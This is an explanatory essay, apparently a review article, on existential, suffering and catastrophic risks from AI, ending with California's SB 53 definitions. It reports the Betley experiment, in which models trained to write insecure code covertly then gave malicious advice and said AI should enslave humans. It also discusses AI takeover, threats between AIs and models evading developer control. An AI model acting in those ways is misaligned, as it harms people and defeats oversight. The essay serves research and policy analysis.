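People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are worth having. According to the essay, they agree because these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once people have plenty of them and have to decide what to use them for. Someone who wants to maximize pleasure and someone who wants people to get what they desire can both support a new hospital, but they would design entirely different minds if they had the power to.

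Past moral progress doesn't guarantee further progress either. Slaves, women and workers gained rights partly by organising and protesting, but farmed chickens can't do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain. People today also judge history by their own values, so it will tend to look like progress to them.

The essay considers whether the answer depends on the nature of morality. If there are objective moral facts, superintelligent advisers might discover them, but these could be so strange that few people would want to act on them. If morality depends on each person's values, people will probably reach different conclusions even after long reflection. Even two people who want to maximise happiness would have to agree on which of a vast number of possible experiences is best.

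Greater wealth might make people more generous, since there is a limit to what anyone can usefully spend on themselves, but the present evidence is not encouraging. The essay estimates that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion they could earn from their fortunes without reducing them.

It presents bargaining as more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Such a bargain would fail if both sides wanted all the galaxies for different purposes, or if one side threatened to create suffering to extract concessions. Bargaining also requires that the people with the right values have some power, so future 4 threatens this route too.

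After weighing these arguments, MacAskill expects a future in which humanity survives to be worth 5–10% of what it could be. His earlier estimate was below 1%, which shows how much such figures depend on the arguments someone has considered recently. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a more basic objection, drawn from the philosopher Karl Popper, that nobody can rank futures without guessing what their inhabitants will learn and come to value, because nobody can know in advance what people will discover. This is a strong objection to a figure like 5–10%, but a weaker one to the claim that a society could make a huge moral mistake without noticing, since ignorance of what later generations will value is one reason to fear such mistakes.

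### Are most prosperous futures nearly as good as the best?

Many readers will think that a common-sense utopia is already close to the best possible future. A second galaxy full of happy people may add less value than the first, and at some point extra people and pleasures may add almost nothing. If value has diminishing returns like this, and one solar system can nearly reach its upper limit, a free and wealthy society would not have to do anything very special to achieve most of the possible value.

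Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this view is harder to make precise than it seems. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, which probably contains countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, the curve is almost a straight line, so twice as much good is again about twice as valuable.

The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes, in which case it matters how the view combines good and bad. Suppose good and bad have separate scores with equal limits, and one happy solar system gets halfway to the upper limit. One miserable solar system then gets halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation that filled every star system it could reach with happiness, except one filled with misery, would lose about half of the possible value.

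If the view subtracts the bad from the good before applying its limit on value, prosperous futures rank close to the best possible. But the view would then also count a future as mostly great if it contained a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of happiness that offset them, and one utopian solar system.

Alternatively, value may keep rising in proportion to the resources people use well. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view even an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. The essay acknowledges the awkward consequence that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be far better than the certainty of a common-sense utopia.

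That is at least as hard to accept as the results the essay counts against diminishing returns. The argument rejects rival views because of their strange implications, so someone who finds this implication the strangest can reasonably keep the view that most prosperous futures are nearly as good as the best. In one of the essay's examples, a person is equally unsure between three views. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on two of them and almost nothing on the third, so its average value is about 0.53, just enough to be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of averaging because it would give the view without a limit far less weight whenever astronomers found that the universe was larger than they had thought.

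### If advanced AI is never built

People might also lose most of the future's possible value by being too cautious. In 2002, Bostrom imagined a world government that permanently stopped technological progress, which would fit his later category of permanent stagnation. A lasting ban on advanced AI could have the same result if humanity needs such AI to cure ageing, settle other stars or build whatever else the best futures contain.

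Few people ask for a permanent ban, and the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence set conditions for lifting the one it proposed. But a temporary ban could become permanent if the conditions were never met, or if rulers came to like the ban. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* notes that people in power could stop technological development to avoid the social and political change it brings.

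Whether a permanent ban on AI would be a catastrophe depends mainly on whether value has diminishing returns to resources. Suppose that building AI now offers an even chance of a future worth 100 or extinction, worth 0, for an expected value of 50. If returns diminish enough that a billion years of good human lives on Earth are worth 80, never building AI is the better choice. If value rises in proportion to resources, those years are worth almost nothing, and a ban would lose nearly all of the 50. On either view, a century's delay would hardly matter in itself, and if it raised the chance of success to 90%, the expected value would be close to 90.

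Some people would not regret a permanent ban even if it kept humanity on Earth. On some environmentalist views, most of the cosmos is best left alone, and some people whose main concern is suffering would be relieved that nobody had spread suffering to other stars.

A ban would also be hard to make permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's reasons for expecting a regime to last depend on AGI, which a regime enforcing a ban would have given up. Its inspectors would be humans, who age, can be bribed and may change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do allow that AI well short of human ability in some areas might be enough to stabilise a regime, so the danger of a permanent ban is greatest if rulers keep powerful surveillance systems while forbidding everything more advanced.

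### Loss without an event

The takeover in future 4 is a catastrophe in the everyday sense, with a date, culprits and victims. Future 5 may have none of these. Moorhouse and MacAskill nevertheless use "moral catastrophe" for a lasting condition, and say that people today live in one, partly because tens of billions of farmed animals suffer every year. They note that many religious believers, socialists and opponents of abortion would also call the present world a moral catastrophe, for different reasons. If nearly every society in history counts as a catastrophe, the word no longer distinguishes disasters from normal conditions.

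Greaves's formula is stricter. MacAskill already expects a future worth 5–10% of the best, so under this formula he would not count one worth 8% as a catastrophe. A particular decision could still qualify if it ended a real chance of something much better. A treaty that permanently divided up the stars might be such a decision.

The percentages can also mislead. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value might sound barren, but it could be the present world with all its harm and pain removed. It would be odd to tell people living in such a world that they had suffered a catastrophe. It would be less odd if their comfort depended on mistreating digital workers, since those workers would be victims even if no human noticed. If the shortfall consisted only of unsettled distant galaxies, "missed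 opportunity" would be the better description.

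## Outcomes worse than extinction

In Future 6, AI systems run vast numbers of suffering digital minds, which on many moral views is worse than an empty universe. Most of the futures discussed so far are bad instead because they lack something, such as people, freedom or the use of distant stars.

The idea that some outcomes are worse than extinction extends a familiar judgment about single lives to whole civilisations. Sotala and Gloor (2017) point out in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that most people accept that some fates are worse than death. In one survey they cite, most of the severely ill hospital patients surveyed rated needing a feeding tube to live, or being unable to get out of bed, as worse than dying. The patients were judging these conditions in advance, but some people who live with bad conditions do choose to die where euthanasia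 is legal. Bostrom's 2013 chart of risks had a level called "hellish" beyond "terminal", though he listed no concrete outcomes under it.

### What counts as an s-risk

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or **s-risk**, as one whose bad outcome would bring about "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly more than Earth has seen in its whole history. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, had defined an s-risk slightly differently, as one that threatens "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large compared with the future suffering that people can expect and could influence. It came from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a small research group whose main aim is to reduce such risks.

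The two definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose we expect the future to contain a million times as much suffering as the past. An event that added ten times the past total would be an s-risk under Sotala and Gloor's definition, but would be too small relative to expected future suffering to count as one under Althaus and Gloor's.

Neither definition requires suffering to outweigh happiness. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already has 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones. They call this an s-risk but not an existential risk, since there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. Sotala and Gloor therefore separate three outcomes:

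- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, more people at some time have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the same is true of everyone who will ever live.

The last two definitions depend only on how many people are happy or suffering, not on how intensely. Under them, a world where 51% of people are mildly happy and 49% are tortured isn't a net suffering outcome, though few people would prefer it to an empty one.

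Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) sorts these risks by cause. *Incidental* s-risks arise when suffering is a by-product of pursuing some other goal. *Agential* ones arise when someone wants to cause harm. *Natural* ones involve no powerful agent. Wild animals starving or being eaten would be an example if such suffering were common on many planets. Baumann worries least about the natural kind because nobody has found any sign of alien life. Factory farming causes suffering incidentally, but it doesn't count as an s-risk because his definition requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today.

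### Suffering as a by-product

Pain evolved because it steers behaviour. If an AI designed robots or software agents to work for it, something like pain might be the most efficient way to steer them too. The AI might also have little use for joy. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory in which fear, anger and disgust each prompt a specific response, while joy leads to play, which builds skills and friendships over time. A ruling AI that supplied its workers with everything they needed might need only the specific responses from them.

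An AI studying human psychology might also simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, then delete them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". If the AI simulated the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common alien civilisations are, it could repeat the suffering of every animal involved.

Any of this could happen only if digital minds can suffer, suffering minds are more efficient or more useful than the alternatives, and whoever is in charge cares too little to choose an alternative anyway. The second condition is the most doubtful. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", moving from lesser to greater pleasure without ever feeling pain, and an AI that can design minds from scratch would not have to copy the ones that evolved. Sotala and Gloor also report an argument by Ben West that people are mostly "not evil, just lazy".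 Machines reduced the demand for slaves, and meat grown from cells could reduce the demand for factory farms. But this is reassuring only if the most efficient method doesn't cause suffering.

The third condition is easier to meet. A misaligned AI might be indifferent to suffering, and an AI that cared only about humans would ignore the suffering of other beings. Even an AI that wanted to maximise happiness might accept suffering to save time. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. An AI that took this literally might send out robots that suffer at once instead of first working out how to build ones that don't.

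### Threats between AI systems

If one powerful AI wants to prevent suffering and another doesn't care about it, the second can threaten to create minds that suffer unless the first gives up resources. The threat need not hurt anyone if the first AI gives in, but it leads to suffering if the first refuses and the second carries it out.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (CLR, April 2026) explains how very capable systems might still fail to reach a deal. Suppose two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both might commit before learning that the other had too. Their demands would then add up to 120%, and neither successor could back down.

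This route requires several powerful systems with conflicting goals, so it disappears if one system rules everything. It also requires a victim that others can hurt by creating suffering. A desire to prevent suffering is therefore a weakness in a negotiation, and Sotala and Gloor warn against simply giving AI that desire as a fallback in case alignment fails.

DiGiovanni's remedy is a **safe Pareto improvement**, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In one version, an AI gives its successor a "surrogate goal", a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. For instance, the successor might mind a certain meaningless pattern being printed slightly more than it minds torture. An enemy would then threaten to print the pattern, and nobody would suffer if the enemy carried out the threat.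 In another version, the parties agree to honour the result of a simulated war, which helps only if nobody inside the simulation can suffer.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default. The agenda addresses the risk that people or early AI systems will rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, but if a war then killed everyone, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The case for this work therefore depends more on how bad a failed negotiation could be than on how likely one is.

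### Cruelty

Romans watched gladiators die for entertainment, and many people today want criminals to suffer. With advanced technology, a punishment might never end. Sotala and Gloor imagine the makers of the first superintelligence giving every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think some owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty.

This could happen only if cruel people had obedient AI and large resources, and nobody else was both able and willing to stop them. A sadist who ruled future 4 would meet all these conditions. Keeping such people out of power is difficult, partly because malevolent traits can coexist with sincere moral convictions, as *What is malevolence?* points out.

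AI systems could also be malicious themselves. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), concentrated on suffering that AI systems would create deliberately during conflicts. CLR's later *Model Persona Research Agenda* adds motives that need no conflict, such as spite and sadism, and its *Summer Update 2026* reports that the group decided to focus this work on malevolent personas.

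Some experimental evidence supports the concern. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises work in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. On unrelated questions, the models then produced malicious advice and statements that AI should enslave humans, in as many as half of the cases tested. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for the insecure code for a computer security class. So malicious behaviour can emerge without anyone training for it directly, but a chatbot that gives malicious answers is very different from a system that aims to cause suffering and plans how to do it.

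### Almost aligned

An AI whose goals nearly match human values could cause a much worse outcome than one that cares only about paperclips. It would have a reason to keep people in existence, but it might be wrong about how to treat them. A paperclip AI would have no such reason, though it might build workers that suffer. Sotala and Gloor give the example of Victorians who opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause "lascivious" dreams. An AI that learned its values from such people might rank propriety above pain relief and enforce that ranking forever.

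If an AI has a complete description of what humans value and tries to maximise those values, a single sign error would make it minimise them instead, which could be worse than extinction. Yudkowsky has proposed never giving an AI the complete description, so that no simple error could make it aim for the worst possible worlds.

This route requires engineers to get most of the way to alignment, make an error that affects how beings live, and be unable to correct it. Many such errors would only produce something like future 5. The dangerous errors are those that make beings' lives bad and also keep them alive.

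### Values below zero

On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the expected future is worth 100, extinction is a loss of 100 and a version of future 6 worth −200 is a loss of 300. An estimate of the probability of extinction alone leaves out this future, because humans survive in it. A measure that treats extinction as the worst possible outcome includes this future but counts it as a loss of only 100.

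This can reverse a decision. Suppose a government has to choose between two policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction (worth 0) | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of a future worth −200 | 0% | 2% |
| Chance of a future worth 100 | 90% | 92% |
| Expected value | 90 | 88 |
| Expected value with a floor at 0 | 90 | 92 |

Policy B is the worse policy, even though it has a lower risk of extinction and a lower overall risk of existential catastrophe (8% against 10%). Bostrom's "maxipok" rule would favour Policy B, because it recommends maximising the probability of any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Greaves's formula has no floor, so it measures the whole loss of 300, but it still gives both bad outcomes the same label.

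Human extinction doesn't always have a value of 0 either. The machines in future 1 feel nothing, but if they used workers that suffered, the future after extinction could have a value far below 0.

### How likely are these futures?

Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks comparable to extinction in severity and probability. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, guesses that s-risks are much less likely than extinction, but says this is hard to know because fewer than 50 people work explicitly on reducing them.

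Althaus and Gloor argue that people underestimate the total risk because they consider each scenario separately. Ten independent scenarios with a 1% chance each would give a nearly 10% chance that at least one occurs. But the scenarios are far from independent, because nearly all of them require machines that can suffer. If machines can't suffer, most of the scenarios are impossible.

*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) ranks AI suffering as the most significant of the risks it examines, but mostly limits this risk to worlds in which AI is conscious. In some of those worlds, people wrongly believe that the machines feel nothing, so they would see no reason to help. The risk also depends on what suffering requires. If simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI would create many of them by accident, but such accidents would be rarer if suffering needs a particular kind of self-model,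 as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested. Cruelty to humans and animals would remain possible in any case, but it would be harder to reach astronomical numbers of victims.

Carl Shulman offers a different reason for optimism, which Sotala and Gloor discuss. Future civilisations might build computers that produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible for each unit of energy. If pleasure and suffering took the same energy to produce, even a slight tendency towards kindness would make total happiness exceed total suffering. This is a reasonable argument against net suffering outcomes. It is a much weaker argument against astronomical suffering, since a civilisation that devoted 1% of a galaxy to cruelty would still cause more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth.

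### How much happiness makes up for suffering?

*Suffering-focused ethics* refers to views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. Some people hold these views because they think the worst off should come first, or that making existing people happy matters more than creating additional happy people. Others think that no amount of pleasure can make up for torture. Some Buddhists and Epicureans regard happiness as merely the absence of suffering.

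Althaus and Gloor express the disagreement as an exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to balance one unit of suffering. Take a future with 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. At a rate of 1, it is worth 990, but at a rate of 200 it is worth −1,000, and extinction would be better. If the two count equally, they expect happiness to outweigh suffering in the future, but they reject some optimists' estimate that there will be a million times more happiness than suffering.

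The most extreme views about suffering have consequences that few people accept. If nothing can make up for torture, a universe of wonderful lives with one torture victim is worse than an empty one. But people with less extreme views also think some outcomes are worse than an empty universe. Classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, think a universe of miserable lives is as bad as an equally large universe of happy lives is good.

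### Does preventing extinction help?

Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, some of which lead to terrible futures. The more weight someone gives to suffering, the less attractive the lottery becomes. Tomasik's *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (2011) argues that settling space would probably increase total suffering, but recommends improving that future instead of opposing it, because many people care about it.

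Work to prevent extinction can make the future better or worse, depending on the kind of work. International stability probably makes both survival and a good future more likely. Disaster shelters might save humanity but leave survivors to rebuild with worse values and fiercer arms races. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* claims that preventing malicious AI personas probably reduces the risks of both extinction and worse outcomes. But the Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* warns that interventions, including the group's own, could make things worse.

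Alignment research is the hardest case. Sotala and Gloor recommend it because an AI that shared human values would try to prevent enormous suffering. But their account of almost-aligned systems implies that partial success could carry a greater risk of such suffering than complete failure. Research that turned an indifferent AI into a nearly aligned one might lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk of future 6 until further work removed the remaining errors.

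## Catastrophes from which humanity could recover

Future 7, the man-made pandemic that kills a billion people, is the only one of the seven futures from which humanity could recover. People who study such disasters disagree about whether preventing them deserves priority in its own right or mainly because one might lead to a permanent catastrophe.

### How many deaths make a global catastrophe?

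In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay collection they edited, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) loosely define a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide. They would count a flu pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, but not an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage. They leave the cut-off between these vague because they see no need yet for a precise one. In both examples, $1 million of damage counts the same as one death, so a financial crisis could qualify without killing anyone. The category includes existential risks as its most severe part.

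Baum's (2009) review of the book gives its threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses, although the editors had offered those figures as a clear case, not a minimum. Atkinson (1999) required the deaths of a quarter of humanity, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2016) required a tenth, which some forecasting questions also use. With about 8.2 billion people alive, these thresholds range from 10 million deaths to more than 2 billion. Future 7, in which about 12% of people die, is a global catastrophe under the one-tenth threshold but not the one-quarter threshold. The world wars meet the 10 million threshold but neither of the other two. Laws on AI use far lower thresholds than any of these.

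Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, call such numerical thresholds arbitrary because they don't mark any deeper reason for concern. The word "global" doesn't help much either, since even a terrorist attack that killed only one tourist from each continent would bring grief to families all over the world. Baum and Barrett prefer a 2014 definition of a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. This definition at least gives a reason for where it draws the line, but nobody knows in advance how much the system can withstand, and forecasters can count deaths more easily than they can measure resilience.

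### Parfit's two wars

The best-known argument for ranking recoverable disasters far below permanent ones comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war with survivors. If humanity's whole possible history were a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. The survivors and their descendants might still have the rest of that history.

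Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to all the happiness that extinction would prevent. Other people care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would regret that the highest achievements of these kinds never came. The argument therefore doesn't depend on adding up happy lives, though adding them up makes the gap look enormous. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham cites an estimate that killing everyone would be about a million times worse than killing 99%. Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives gives a similar ratio when divided by the eight billion deaths in a war that kills 99%.

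Baum and Barrett object that this reasoning assumes the surviving 1% would quickly rebuild. They distinguish three paths after a global catastrophe: extinction, recovery, and survival without recovery, in which a diminished population lives on until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If the survivors never recovered, the war that killed 99% could be nearly as great a loss as extinction.

Parfit's ranking depends on the chance, r, that the survivors of a war that kills 99% of people would recover. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 if civilisation continues or recovers, and almost nothing otherwise. The war then leaves an expected value of 100r, so it loses 100 × (1 − r) compared with peace, and extinction would lose another 100r. If r is 95%, the losses are 5 and 95, as Parfit thought. If r is 30%, they are 70 and 30, and the majority he disagreed with is right. The second loss is larger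 whenever recovery is more likely than not, but it is "very much greater" only if recovery is very likely. Recovery need not be quick, since a delay of several thousand years matters little over a billion.

### The probability of no recovery

The same idea gives a formula for how much a catastrophe contributes to existential risk:

contribution = probability of the catastrophe × probability of no recovery

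If a pandemic of this size has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity would have a 5% chance of never recovering from it, the chance that it happens and humanity never recovers is 10% × 5% = 0.5%. In the remaining 9.5%, the pandemic happens and humanity recovers, as in future 7. People living through the pandemic wouldn't know whether humanity would recover.

In their 2026 preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, permanent disempowerment, and irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people may survive but lose the ability to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.

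Recovery from a catastrophe means avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment and curtailed potential. A society that rebuilt its cities after a pandemic but remained under the permanent rule of AI systems would not have recovered. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome does not reliably give the chance of recovery, because the same event might cause several of them. If each outcome has a 2% chance after a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is between 2%, if they always occur together, and 6%, if no two ever do.

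The preprint adds a second term for permanent outcomes that occur without a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human influence. If such outcomes had a 2% chance in the example above, total existential risk would be 2.5%, and the pandemic would account for only a fifth of it. Anyone who studies only sudden disasters in effect treats the second term as zero.

Looking at recoverability alone can also be misleading. Suppose the 10% chance of a pandemic consists of an 8% chance of a milder one, with a 1% chance of no recovery, and a 2% chance of a severe one, with a 21% chance of no recovery. The total chance of a pandemic without recovery is then 0.5%. A vaccine that prevented every milder pandemic would cut this to 0.42%, but the chance of no recovery if a pandemic happened would rise from 5% to 21%, because only severe pandemics would remain. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore advise comparing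 the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance of no recovery from it.

### Would civilisation recover?

The historical record is encouraging, though limited. Bostrom and Cirkovic list events that each killed more than 10 million people, including the An Shi Rebellion in eighth-century China, the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 flu, both world wars and the famine of the Great Leap Forward. Humanity as a whole recovered from all of them.

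None of these came close to killing 99% of the world's people, though, and in most cases large parts of the world escaped the worst. The list also includes the epidemics that reached the Americas with European colonisers. Many of the peoples they struck never regained control of their land, even where their numbers later grew. This may be the most relevant case for AI, since a weakened humanity might likewise lose control to something stronger before it recovered.

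The evidence is also biased. Historians exist only in a world that has avoided extinction and total collapse, so they would find a record of recoveries however great the danger had been. Bostrom and Cirkovic list this kind of selection effect among the special difficulties of assessing existential risks.

The remaining evidence is mostly argument. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a disaster that destroyed the world's institutions would not kill everyone without some further mechanism. Rebuilding would depend on how much knowledge and ability to organise survived. They give no numerical estimates. Baum and Barrett suspect that survivors would often fail to recover. The 5% in the example is an illustration, and there is little evidence to rule out 0.1% or 50%.

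### Reasons for separate priority

The simplest reason to prioritise future 7 is that a billion people would die. A 10% chance of it means 100 million expected deaths, and the victims would lose as much whether or not civilisation later recovered. The interests of people alive today could justify a great deal of effort to prevent it, without any view about the far future.

Smaller disasters are also more frequent, so people can learn from one before the next arrives. Some are easy to study too. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting craters and tracking objects near the Earth. But Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that no rigorous method gives the probability of a serious biological attack in the next decade, and they warn that studying only measurable risks would mean ignoring many of the largest. Future 7 begins with a man-made pathogen, so its probability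 is also hard to estimate, even though humanity could recover from it.

Finally, a disaster can leave the world less able to cope with the next one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI systems may magnify other existential risks, as well as harming people today. Suppose humanity recovers from the pandemic, but the poorer and more suspicious governments left behind handle AI badly, raising the chance of a permanent AI takeover by five percentage points. The pandemic then adds 10% × 95% × 5%, or nearly 0.5 percentage points, to the overall chance of a permanent takeover, which is about as much as the chance of never recovering from the pandemic itself.

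This last argument differs from the others because it treats future 7 as a step towards something permanent, so someone who cared only about humanity's long-term potential could fully accept it. Only the deaths and the suffering that comes with them are reasons to prioritize preventing future 7 for its own sake.

### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes the idea of weakened resilience further. She describes a *decisive* hypothesis, in which existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a superintelligence taking over. She contrasts this with an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event, possibly a modest one, causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

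Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda and fake evidence have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, citizens who trust nothing they read are less likely to follow official advice in an emergency.

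A series of disruptions is more dangerous if each one increases the danger from the next. Suppose five disruptions occur, and each has a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse. The chance that at least one does so is about 5%. If each disruption instead doubles the danger from the next, the chances are 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, and the total is about 28%. An analyst who examined only the first disruption would see a minor problem. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* similarly argues that existential outcomes may arise from interacting processes, many of which might not seem to merit attention on their own, even as global catastrophic risks.

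Kasirzadeh's hypothesis describes how a catastrophe could come about and does not change the definition of the outcome. Her scenario ends in breakdown, whereas under gradual disempowerment society may go on working smoothly without human influence. The last step of her argument is the weakest. She draws on research showing that failures can cascade through interdependent networks, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that the models in this research do not establish a route to extinction or permanent loss. Societies also repair damage between shocks, so the danger accumulates only if new harm arrives faster than people can deal with it. She does not try to say where the critical thresholds lie.

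### Does one concern crowd out the other?

The case against giving recoverable catastrophes separate priority is that money and researchers are limited, so work on recoverable harm displaces work on permanent harm. Bostrom argues that on many theories of value, even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. Using his figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 100 million lives, as many as eliminating a 10% chance of future 7.

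Baum and Barrett resist this conclusion. They compare saving one person for certain with a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction, which by Bostrom's count is worth a million lives. They don't think the second option is obviously better, because saving a person could also have effects that last into the distant future. But nobody can predict whether those effects would be good or bad, so this is a weak objection. A better reply is that the two kinds of work often overlap. Disease surveillance and faster vaccines would help against both future 7 and a pandemic that might kill everyone. There is less overlap for research on misaligned AI, which would do little to stop a person from using an obedient system to make a pathogen.

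Critics of the whole subject more often make the opposite complaint, that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version of this argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper doubts that such talk caused the investment, since the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation and may also have led to the fears. But it accepts that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

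*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi that tested whether accounts of existential risk distract people from current harms. People who read such accounts became more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about current harms. This is evidence against the idea that worrying more about one risk makes people worry less about others. It leaves open whether existential risk crowds out other subjects in research funding, regulation or the choice of experts, where resources are limited.

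## Definitions in law, official reports and company policies

Laws on AI set their thresholds far below the ten million deaths that some scholars of global catastrophe use as a minimum. California's law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. OpenAI's policy sets its threshold at thousands of casualties. Official reports often give no number and refer instead to "loss of control".

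### Why lawmakers choose harms they can count

A court can count deaths, but it cannot measure lost potential, because the evidence would not exist for centuries and the judge would first have to decide what makes a future good.

Legal duties also have to apply before the harm occurs, because fining a company after a disaster does little for the people who died in it, and after an extinction nobody would be left to impose the fine. Lawmakers must therefore tell companies in advance which harms to look for. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that July, quotes the International AI Safety Report on the dilemma this creates. Rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but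 he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

California, and later New York and Illinois, specified a countable harm and attached duties to the *risk* of it.

### California's "catastrophic risk"

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI rules as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above a certain size. Frontier models are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The developer's work includes storing a model and using it within the company, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone outside the company uses it.

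To be large enough, the harm must either kill or seriously injure at least 51 people or cause property losses of over $1 billion. An attack that seriously injured 51 people would therefore be large enough even if they all survived. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. Without that exception, a product release that cut a competitor's market value by more than $1 billion could count as a catastrophe.

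The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

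Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both a large enough harm and one of the kinds of conduct the law lists. A model that could escape its developer's control for an hour but could not foreseeably cause 51 casualties or a billion dollars of damage would not pose a catastrophic risk. *California's SB 53*, a guide to the law from the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, lists the size of the harm and the kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough.

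Three exclusions narrow the definition further. Information from a model does not count if people could find it in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count either. Harm that a model causes in combination with other software counts only if the model contributed materially.

Most of the law's duties refer to this definition. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about these risks. But the law does not prohibit companies from creating a catastrophic risk, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation.

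### How 100 became 50

Between July and September 2025, legislators broadened the bill's definition by lowering its threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, but they narrowed it in other ways. The July version covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law covers only a single incident. The July version also included models that merely assisted in a cyberattack, and crimes that a model committed with "limited" human intervention. The final law includes such crimes only if there was no meaningful oversight.

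Suppose an AI system steals $2 billion through a million small frauds over a year. A prosecutor could have called this a scheme under the July wording, but under the final wording the state would have to argue that the million frauds were one incident.

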